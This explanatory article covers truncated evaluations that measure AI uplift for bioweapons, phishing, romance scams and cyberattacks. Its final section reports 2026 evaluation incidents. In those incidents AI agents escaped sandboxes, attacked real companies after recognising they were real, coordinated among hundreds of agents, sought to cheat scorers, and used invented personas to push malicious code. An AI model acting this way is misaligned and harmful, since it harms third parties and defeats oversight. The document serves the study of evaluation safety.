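# Truncated Evaluations: Measuring AI Help with Dangerous Tasks Without Completing Them

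## What is a truncated evaluation, and why stop a task early?

A truncated evaluation tests only part of a dangerous task, so that the harm never happens. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run these tests to learn whether AI systems would help someone carry out an attack, such as releasing a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Letting a volunteer attempt the whole task would be irresponsible, so evaluators run some of the steps, stop, and reason about the rest.

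Suppose, for example, that a prankster wants to turn the water in a town fountain green overnight. The prank has five stages: plan (choose a dye and work out how much to use), acquire (buy the dye and some parts), build (put together a dispenser with a timer), test (try it in a bathtub) and use (leave it running in the fountain). The town council wants to find out whether a chatbot makes the prank easier, without anyone dyeing the fountain. It recruits forty volunteers who know nothing about dyes or timers. Twenty get a chatbot and internet search, and the other twenty get only internet search. Everyone writes a plan and then places an order with a mock online shop, which records the order and ships nothing. The test ends there, after the second of the five stages. Fifteen people in the chatbot group have ordered everything the dispenser needs, compared with nine in the search-only group.

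### The parts of such a test

The ordered steps from plan to use form a *task chain*. The *harmful endpoint* is the final outcome that the evaluation must never produce, which here is the green fountain. The *stopping point* is the last step that the evaluation allows, which here is the order at the mock shop.

A *milestone* is a step with a stated pass criterion, which lets evaluators record partial progress. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set one for each of five laboratory tasks they gave to 153 beginners. For the simplest task, diluting a dye with a pipette, full success required an error of at most 5% on all fifteen dilutions and the same limit on the spread between repeats. The milestone allowed 10%. The researchers added this milestone on the second day of the trial because early success rates were low and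 participants needed some kind of pass to move on to the next tasks.

Passing every milestone separately falls short of *end-to-end success*, which means completing every step in one continuous effort, with each step starting from what the previous one produced. A prankster who builds a good dispenser from a kit the council gives him never has to deal with having bought the wrong pump. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own trial, where participants did the laboratory steps as separate tasks and never joined them into one workflow.

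The twenty volunteers without the chatbot are the *control group*. If the council assigns people to the two groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in their access to the chatbot, so the council can attribute any gap between their results to the chatbot, allowing for chance. Researchers call this design a randomized controlled trial. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the control group may use, because a chatbot may help much more than a search engine but no more than a helpful chemist. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had run or were running such trials on language models for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and found that some studies limit the control group to basic internet search while others allow human experts or other software.

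*Uplift* is the change in performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Some organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance, the UK's AI institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive versions of a model. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because the name implies an increase, and some of these studies find none.

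Uplift can be measured as a difference or a ratio. In the fountain test, 75% of the chatbot group and 45% of the control group reached the stopping point, a difference of 30 percentage points. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, which here gives 0.75 / 0.45, or about 1.7. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio goes to infinity, which they propose treating as a sign that the AI has made a new capability possible. That inference is risky in a small study, because if one person in twenty could do the task unaided, a control group of twenty would still contain no successes about 36% of the time.

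A *proxy task* is a safe task whose result evaluators take as evidence about a dangerous one. Ordering from the mock shop is a proxy for buying the materials. Two papers from late 2024 set different standards for a proxy. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) requires that the task be feasible to test and that performance on it correlate with performance on the real capability. Where the aim is to show that a system is safe, *Declare and Justify* (2024) requires that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The mock shop could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. People who write good orders probably build better dispensers, but a prankster who already has food colouring doesn't need to order any.

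The central problem with a truncated evaluation is that it collects data before the end of the task, while the evaluator wants to know about the final result. The council counted orders, but it cares about fountains. Suppose the chatbot is good at shopping lists but poor at explaining timers, so that only a fifth of its fifteen successful users would have gone on to finish, compared with a third of the nine successful searchers. Each group would then produce three green fountains, and the final uplift would be zero. If two thirds of those fifteen chatbot users would have finished instead, they would produce ten fountains to the searchers' three. The council's data would be the same in both cases because it only counted orders.

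### Why evaluators stop

Given that problem, evaluators need good reasons to stop a task early. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two, saying that end-to-end evaluations may be impossible because of ethics or cost. In its example, evaluators cannot watch to see whether an amateur with an AI system manages to build a biological weapon. They can check whether the system helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test about one of the processes involved, though passing the test is many steps short of building the weapon.

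The most obvious ethical reason to stop a task early is that finishing it could endanger the people in the room and the public. *Safety Cases* (2024) says that directly testing whether an AI system can develop a bioweapon would itself be dangerous, so developers should construct safe proxies. Steps well before the endpoint can be dangerous too, because beginners make mistakes. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience, and concluded that a protocol has to be safe even when it fails. That rules out ingredients that are harmless separately but hazardous together, even if the instructions never call for combining them, because someone may combine them anyway.

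Computer security tests raise a similar worry, but the participant may be an AI system and the laboratory is connected to other people's machines. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories and, after such failures, should not try to.

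Law and research ethics also limit how far a test can go. Breaking into a stranger's network is generally a crime, even for research. An ethics board usually reviews studies with human participants, and both Hong and colleagues and the Los Alamos team obtained ethics approval and their participants' written consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without US federal funding may not need formal review, but they recommend seeking it anyway, partly for legitimacy. Volunteers can consent only to risks to themselves, so the risk to other people alone rules out the last stages of most of the chains that evaluators worry about.

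A less obvious reason to stop early is that the test itself can produce dangerous knowledge. A completed run leaves behind a procedure shown to work, a log of which advice fixed which mistake, and at least one person who has done the task. Researchers call such knowledge an information hazard. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that uplift experiments can expose methods with both good and harmful uses, and want national AI institutes to register study plans in repositories with restricted access. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks of publishing before they published. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks evaluators to disclose as much about the design of an uplift task as information hazards permit. Of the sixteen studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with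 their interviewees, three were not expected to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

Stopping early reduces this hazard but does not remove it. In some chains the plan is the sensitive part, so a test that ends with an excellent written plan has already produced what its designers worried about.

Studying a task from start to finish also takes a long time. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each, so a participant who attended everything spent 156 hours in the laboratory. Even so, the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The Los Alamos team says that studies like its own can take months to plan and run, and the interviews by Paskov and colleagues suggest that rigorous studies of long tasks take months or years. AI systems change during that time. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during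 Hong and colleagues' eight weeks, and the participants with AI access got both. If anyone could run a study of the full chain, most people might have stopped using the systems it tested by the time it finished.

Unlike the other reasons for stopping early, cost can be addressed with more money. A bigger budget lets an evaluator follow people through more steps of the task using harmless materials, though the harmful endpoint remains unacceptable at any budget. Many tests seem to stop well before ethics would require it, so a reader may fairly ask whether a given test ended for financial or ethical reasons.

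### A person with help, or an agent alone

Evaluators run truncated tests both on people working with AI help, like the volunteers in the fountain test, and on AI agents working alone. An AI agent is a model that can take many actions in sequence, such as running commands on a computer, without a human choosing each one. Shah and colleagues list the two as separate forms of evaluation, and recommend trials with people when it is hard to infer from other proxy tasks how much a model would help different kinds of attacker.

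Agent tests are easier to repeat, and in computer security they can cover many steps. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. It acknowledges that even the hard ones test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps together. So it also built a simulated company network with a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. An agent can attempt the whole attack, but the test is still truncated because the company is simulated, and a real company's staff may notice the intrusion.

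A score for an AI working alone does not carry over to a person using it, or vice versa. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had several models with beginners who had only the internet, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Access to the models helped a good deal, but the models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. People ask the wrong question or discard good advice. In physical work, a person using a chatbot can do better than the chatbot alone, which can plan the fountain prank and place the order but cannot build the dispenser. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions in every study: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and the two together.

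How much an AI system helps also depends on who is using it. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and asks how many of the missing rungs an AI system can supply. A prankster who works in a dye factory starts at the third stage of the chain, so a test that ends at the second can't measure how much the system would help him. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about lone actors, organised groups and insiders, and recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise.

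### One family, several names

"Truncated evaluation" is a descriptive label for a family of designs that have several names in the literature. Papers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, mostly use the term "proxy tasks". Shah and colleagues mention milestones as a way to see gradual improvement that a single pass-or-fail result would hide. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a "segmented" protocol, in which a participant who fails one stage can still attempt the next. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed talk about measuring sub-tasks, and other writers describe staged tasks.

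The names describe different features of a design, and one study can have all of them. The fountain test has a proxy (the mock shop) and a milestone (the complete order). It would also be segmented if the council gave a good plan to the volunteers who failed to write a workable one and let them shop with it.

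## Where can a task be cut, and what replaces the missing steps?

The town council stopped its fountain test at the mock shop. It could have stopped earlier, when the volunteers handed in their written plans, or later, after they had built the dispenser and tried it in a bathtub. People who evaluate AI help with more serious tasks have similar choices. They can leave out the last steps, replace a dangerous step with something safe, or test the steps separately. Six designs are common, and many studies use more than one.

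### Stopping at a written answer

The easiest place to cut a task is before anyone carries out any of its steps. A person or a model writes an answer or a plan, which is then graded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test of this kind for biological weapons. The questions cover five stages, which the company calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, after the company had compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an earlier test in which experts and novices answered questions about the same five stages using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions.

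This design can cover every stage of the chain, including the last, because writing about a stage is much safer than doing it. Evaluators can also repeat it easily for each new model. But the grader has to guess whether the text would work. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons through an open-source model and asked fifteen specialists to rate the answers. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.32 for accuracy and 4.75 for completeness, meaning whether they gave enough detail to carry out the task. Nobody carried out the task, so the completeness score is a prediction. A microbiologist may also unconsciously fill a gap in the instructions that would stop a beginner.

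Vaccaro and colleagues make a related complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. These exercises end as soon as the harmful text appears, so they don't show whether a user could do anything with it.

### Stopping after a real action

Studies of fraud can go further than a written answer, because the first things a victim does are often harmless in themselves. For example, clicking a link hurts nobody if it leads to a page that explains the experiment. Most of these studies look at phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to get money, passwords or access. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation.

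Some phishing studies stop before participants even click a link. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious five emails looked, three of them malicious and two benign. Participants who saw real phishing emails rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than the benign ones, while those who saw emails written by a language model rated them 0.36 points less suspicious. But the participants were judging emails for a survey, and people reading their own inbox may be more careful or much less careful.

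Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured clicks by 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities and randomly assigned to four groups. The control group got an adapted spam message, and the second group got an email written by human experts. The third got emails researched and written entirely by an AI tool, and the fourth got emails from the same tool after a person had checked them. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the researchers would record clicks.

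| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a human checking | 56% |

The AI emails clearly got more clicks than the spam. It is less certain that they did as well as the experts' email, because with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed even a twenty-point difference. The click rates may also be too low in every group. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have opened the email.

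The researchers also wanted to know whether such a campaign would make money, so they needed to know what share of the people who click go on to pay. This is a *conditional completion rate*, the share of people reaching the stopping point who would finish the chain. Their study stopped at the click, and they found no credible estimate elsewhere, so they used sales figures from legitimate marketing. The median rate was 2.35%, and rates ranged from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and beverages.

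The expected revenue from one email is the payoff from a successful fraud, times the chance of a click, times the conditional completion rate. With a payoff of $136 and a 53.8% chance of a click, a fully automated email earns about $0.44 at the low completion rate, $1.72 at the median and $5.78 at the high one. It costs about $0.63, which covers five cents for computing and a web domain plus a minute of the attacker's time at the average US wage. The attacker therefore loses about $11 an hour at the low rate, but makes about $66 an hour at the median and $310 at the high rate. Since the click rate is the same in all three cases, whether the fraud is profitable depends on the completion rate, which is taken from estate agents and food companies.

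One way to narrow this gap is to record several actions. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a phishing exercise on about 9,000 employees of a large public university, which logged whether people opened the email, clicked the link and entered their login details. Emails written by a language model did about as well as those written by communications professionals. From these logs, an evaluator can see how many people click the link but don't enter their login details, which is one piece of the missing rate.

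Bethany and colleagues also cite research on real phishing campaigns, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. That rate is near the top of the range borrowed from marketing, and it would put the automated emails well above break-even. This assumes that students who click on a personalised research invitation behave like the victims of those campaigns, which neither study tested.

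A third click study describes a truncated result in terms that can make it sound complete. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California, between one and three emails each. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers and about 4.5% of the emails. The paper calls itself an end-to-end evaluation and describes the twelve people as compromised, but the link opened a page about the study, and nobody lost a password or money. The human study also included no emails written by people for comparison, so it can't show whether AI makes this kind of fraud more effective. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which the researchers think may have made them more cautious than usual.

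### A week-long test of a romance scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, a fraud that can take months. The scammer builds an emotional relationship by text, then steers the victim into a fake investment. The paper divides the scam into three stages: hook (first contact), line (building trust) and sinker (taking the money). Its experiment tested the line and ended with a harmless version of the sinker.

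Of the 32 people who enrolled in the experiment, 22 completed it. Each participant was told to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners worked at the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day agenda based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the chats platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless mobile app, much as a scammer would push a fake investment platform.

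The AI agent got 46% of participants to comply, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007 on the overall score) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

The difference in compliance is large, but only about ten people complied in one group and four in the other, so a few different decisions would have closed much of it. The groups also received different requests. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may prefer productivity apps. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, the pressure of forced labour, so this comparison probably understates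 what human scammers can do.

The experiment's request involved an app, which is much less to ask for than a person's life savings. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% reflects trust and does not predict financial loss. They also interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, who said that the workers who build the trust hand the victim over to senior specialists for the sinker. In the experiment, the same partner built the trust and made the request. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a victim's trust survives the handover, or whether an AI could do the specialists' job.

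### Using harmless materials

For physical tasks, an evaluator can keep people working past the planning stage by giving them a *harmless substitute*, a safe material, target or request in place of a dangerous one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, beginners practised on safe materials. This keeps the physical difficulty of the work, because beginners have to carry out a chatbot's instructions with real equipment and can fail at a step that looked easy on paper.

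Results from a substitute organism carry over only if it is as hard to work with as the dangerous one, and if the AI system has as much information about one as about the other. Ackerman and colleagues doubt that the second condition holds. Less public information exists on laboratory work with a dangerous, controlled organism than with a common one, but there may be more historical writing on its use as a weapon. A model might therefore be better or worse at helping with the dangerous organism, and a test on the substitute would not show which. They argue that written questions can name the dangerous organism at less risk, because theirs come without model answers. A laboratory exercise for beginners cannot reduce the risk in this way.

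People who know that a spill is harmless may also work faster and try again more often than people who are afraid of the material.

### Taking the chain apart

Evaluators can also test the steps separately without joining them. OpenAI graded answers for each of its five stages independently and reported that its models seemed able to put together relevant information on all five. In phishing research, different teams have tested different steps. Most studies test the message, but a real attack usually needs a convincing website behind the link. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) tests the website alone.

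Testing each step as a separate task shows which steps are hard, and a participant who fails one step still produces data on the others. But it doesn't measure whether the steps fit together. For example, a tool that writes good emails and a tool that builds good websites could still produce an email about a research job that links to a page about parcel delivery.

A similar design starts each test from a *prepared state*, which the evaluator sets up as if all earlier steps had succeeded. Google DeepMind researchers used it in 2024 to test AI agents on long computer tasks. They divided each task into milestones and measured how often an agent could get from one to the next, even when it rarely reached the later ones unaided. The segmented protocol that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend is similar, but it tests people in a laboratory.

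Without prepared states, evaluators may learn almost nothing about the later steps, because so few participants reach them. But a prepared state is usually tidier than the one a participant would have reached alone, which can make the later steps easier. For example, an agent that has broken into a computer by itself may have set off alarms or left half its tools behind. A prepared state can also make the later steps harder, since an agent may struggle in a situation it did not create and does not fully understand.

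### Running the whole chain in a simulation

In a simulation, participants can attempt every step in order, because nothing outside the simulation changes. UK AISI, for example, built a simulated company network for its 32-step attack. Mistakes at one step carry over to the next, as they would in a real attack, and the agent has to work out for itself what to do after each success.

Simulation suits computer security because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. Biology is harder to simulate, but recorded data can sometimes replace a physical step. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents hazardous biological design tasks and scores the results against published laboratory measurements, so nobody has to make anything. The benchmark can only include tasks for which good measurements already exist, so it would not detect an agent's talent for designs that nobody has measured.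 A high score shows that an agent can choose a design, but not that a person could produce it in a laboratory.

Any simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not think of or could not afford to include. Simulated networks, for example, often lack staff who might notice an intruder.

### Why studies mix the designs

Of these designs, only the two that end at a written answer or a click strictly truncate the chain, because they leave out the remaining steps. Harmless substitutes and simulations may run to the last step, with something safe in place of the danger. Separate tasks and prepared states change how the steps connect, but don't make any step safer by themselves. Releasing a pathogen would be as unacceptable in a stand-alone exercise as at the end of a chain, so these two designs need one of the others to deal with the dangerous steps.

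Studies mix designs because the steps of a chain carry different risks. In a romance scam, conversation is fairly safe under supervision, so Gressel and colleagues used real conversations with real people. They could not safely take anyone's savings, so they substituted the app for that step and stopped there. Using the safest design throughout would have meant asking experts to grade imaginary chats, and they would have learned much less about trust.

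### A chain can also be cut at the start

Many studies skip the beginning of a task as well as the end, though most discussion of truncation is about the missing end. The romance-scam experiment told participants to talk to their partners every day. A real scammer has to get a stranger to reply to a wrong-number message and then keep replying, and many targets drop off at this point. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test this stage.

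In the phishing study with four groups, sign-up details replaced part of the research on targets. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, and the researchers gave both to the AI tool. The tool then found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in only 4% of cases. Heiding and colleagues say the sign-up details made it easy to identify the right person, even for common names. An attacker with only a name and an email address might do worse.

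Delivery is also a step in a phishing attack. In one sixty-day period, the security systems at the university in the study by Bethany and colleagues caught 18,693 phishing attempts and missed 934, or about one in twenty. A test that sends its emails straight to people's inboxes skips the step where most of those attempts failed.

Participants in tests of laboratory work usually receive the materials, the equipment and sometimes the key scientific paper. A beginner who receives the right paper does not have to know that it exists, find it among a hundred similar ones, or realise that the most promising-looking one is wrong. Help with that search may be one of the most useful things a chatbot offers, so providing the paper can hide the chatbot's uplift as well as the task's difficulty. If the control group gets the paper too, the results may show no difference between the groups even though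 the chatbot would have saved its users weeks.

Evaluators can reasonably cut the start of a task if they want to study people who already have the materials, such as insiders. But the result then applies only to those people, and a success rate among participants given a head start will usually overstate how often others would succeed.

### Choosing the stopping point

A sensible way to choose a stopping point is to list the task's steps in order, find the ones that hold people back, and stop after as many of those as can safely be included.

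*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, December 2025) contains one of the most detailed public descriptions of the mapping step. The researchers began with a draft map of a bacterial attack and asked ten biosecurity experts to correct it. The corrected map has nine categories, from deciding to seek a weapon to avoiding detection, which divide into 27 elements. The same experts then listed 117 tasks within these elements. Acquisition has the most tasks, with 24, and production has 20. Seven experts and eight people without technical training wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers removed questions that were duplicates, unclear, easy to answer without AI or not specific to biological attacks, which left 1,361.

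The experts also labelled each task in ways that help an evaluator choose a stopping point. They marked it as essential or merely helpful, noted whether it applied to every kind of attack or only some, and estimated how much an AI system could help with it, from "None" to "Extensive". An evaluator would want to include essential tasks with high estimates before stopping. The labels do not include how often people fail at a task, which is what makes it a bottleneck, so an evaluator has to get this from past cases or trials.

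The researchers call their map a schema rather than a "chain" because the experts' comments showed that the process loops back and has alternative routes. This makes it harder to choose where a test should stop. If a step is a bottleneck on one route and attackers can take another, a test that ends just after that step may be a poor measure of the overall risk. The bottlenecks also depend on who is attacking. A small group may struggle to make any weapon, while a state may mainly need help with scale.

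*Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the process into just two phases, planning and design followed by physical execution. This division is too coarse for choosing among laboratory steps, but it does separate out physical execution, which tests of written answers never include. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework for concentrating on tasks without covering the whole life cycle of misuse or providing an explicit scale of escalation. Such a scale would be useful for deciding where to cut a task, because the evaluator needs to know how much closer to harm each further step would bring a participant.

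A good map is itself sensitive. Ackerman and colleagues published the categories and elements but restrict the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. As far as they know, nobody who develops such benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the map rests on past cases and on reasoning about what an attacker would need. Fraud researchers have an advantage because they can interview people who have committed fraud.

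Even with good information, it may be unclear which step holds people back. In one scam operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, but the insiders said the bosses gave the last stage only to their most skilled people. The week-long experiment stopped just before that stage. That was a reasonable place to stop if labour limits how many people the scammers can cheat, but it left out the most important step if the limit is skill at the last stage.

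The choice is easier for the fountain. Suppose the council asks retired pranksters and learns that almost anyone can order dye and a pump, but most dispensers leak or go off at the wrong time. A test that stops at the mock shop would then miss the hard part. The council can safely move the stopping point from the second of the five stages to the fourth, letting volunteers build their dispensers and try them in a bathtub but not in the fountain.

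The table compares the six designs. The safety column assumes that the evaluators run the test competently.

| Design | Realism | Safety | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a written answer or plan | Low: nobody acts on the text | High for participants, but the text itself may be dangerous | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Stop after an early real action | High up to the stopping point | High if the action is harmless and participants learn the truth afterwards | How many people would go on to the harmful endpoint |
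| Use a harmless substitute in physical steps | High for handling and equipment, lower for the material | Fairly high, though ordinary laboratory accidents remain possible | Whether the AI helps as much with the dangerous material, and how people behave around it |
| Test the steps as separate tasks | Moderate for each step, low for the chain | Depends on how each task handles its dangerous parts | Whether the results of one step work in the next |
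| Start from a prepared state at each milestone | Moderate: the starting position is tidier than in real use | Depends on how each segment handles its dangerous parts | Whether participants would have reached that state, and in what condition |
| Run the whole chain in a simulation | High for the order of steps, limited by what the builders included | High if the simulation is isolated from real systems | Whatever the simulation leaves out, often the reactions of other people |

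## What keeps a test from running past its stopping point?

Suppose the town council takes the retired pranksters' advice and lets its volunteers build their dispensers and try them in a bathtub. By the end of the week, dozens of people may have a working machine for turning the fountain green. The council can tell them not to use it. It can also post a guard at the fountain who can send them home, or drain the fountain until the test is over.

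Evaluators of more serious tasks have the same options. An *instruction* works only if the participant or AI agent understands and obeys it. A *supervisor* who can halt the run doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but has to notice the problem, see how serious it is and act before the harm happens. A *physical or technical limit* makes the endpoint unreachable, so it should hold even if nobody is watching and the participant is determined to go on. It fails if someone sets it up wrongly or the participant finds a way around it, as a volunteer could by walking to the next town after the fountain is drained.

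### Studies with people

In laboratory studies, the strongest limit is the choice of materials. A volunteer who ignores instructions and evades supervision still can't grow a dangerous organism if the lab doesn't contain one. But participants leave with whatever they learned, so evaluators also have to decide what is safe to teach.

An ethics board checks the risks to participants and what they have agreed to, and it can refuse a study or suspend it later. It is less suited to judging whether the results would help an attacker. Under US federal rules on research with people, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge as risks of the study. A board that follows those rules could approve a study that treats its volunteers well but publishes results useful to a terrorist.

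Biosafety rules protect the people in and around a laboratory. They sort work into four levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous organisms, and many institutions have a committee that checks the level before work begins. A study with harmless substitutes usually qualifies for one of the lower levels, because the level depends mainly on the material being handled. But a beginner who practises on a safe organism may learn a skill that works on a dangerous one.

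An expert advisory board, like the one Hong and colleagues consulted before publishing, can cover some of what the other two leave out. Ideally, the board should review the study design as well as the draft paper, because cutting a paragraph from the paper can't undo what participants have already learned. Advisers usually can't stop a study themselves, so this check depends on the researchers' willingness to listen.

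During the sessions, beginners work slowly and in plain view, so a staff member who sees someone reach for the wrong bottle has time to step in. AI agents work much faster, sometimes with thousands running at once, and people often read the records of their work only afterwards.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. All three had given the agents hacking puzzles and switched off some of the safeguards used in the public versions, to measure the models' full capabilities. The three tests had different limits and failed in different ways.

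In tests run with an outside company called Irregular, Anthropic told its models in the prompt that their environment was an offline simulation. Anthropic thought the models had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines could reach the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations.

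The three models involved behaved differently. After failing to reach a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real one with the same name in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model broke into one company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

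Nobody at Anthropic was watching closely enough to stop these incidents. The earliest happened in April, and the company found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

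Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a working barrier, and its agents broke through it. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access but with access to an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

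OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI-risk nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, reported on the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. They found that the agents mainly sought clues about how the test was scored. A few agents refused to join, but many joined even though their written reasoning described the attack as out of scope and unethical.

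Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

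People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were misusing the software service, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July and the company rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Supervisors had the power to halt the test, but they underestimated what they were seeing.

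UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. It deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. It didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models with safety training didn't need that instruction. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates may not hold elsewhere, partly because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

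In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Staff ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the agents had begun acting against real targets on 25 July.

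### Better instructions and faster supervisors

All three organisations have since strengthened their stops. The simplest change is in the wording of instructions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left the connection open, the order still applies, but the claim is false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

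Good instructions probably help a lot. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standard instructions and software of its public products. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have joined. It's hard to say whether those seven would have given up or got in anyway. The finding comes from preliminary experiments that changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

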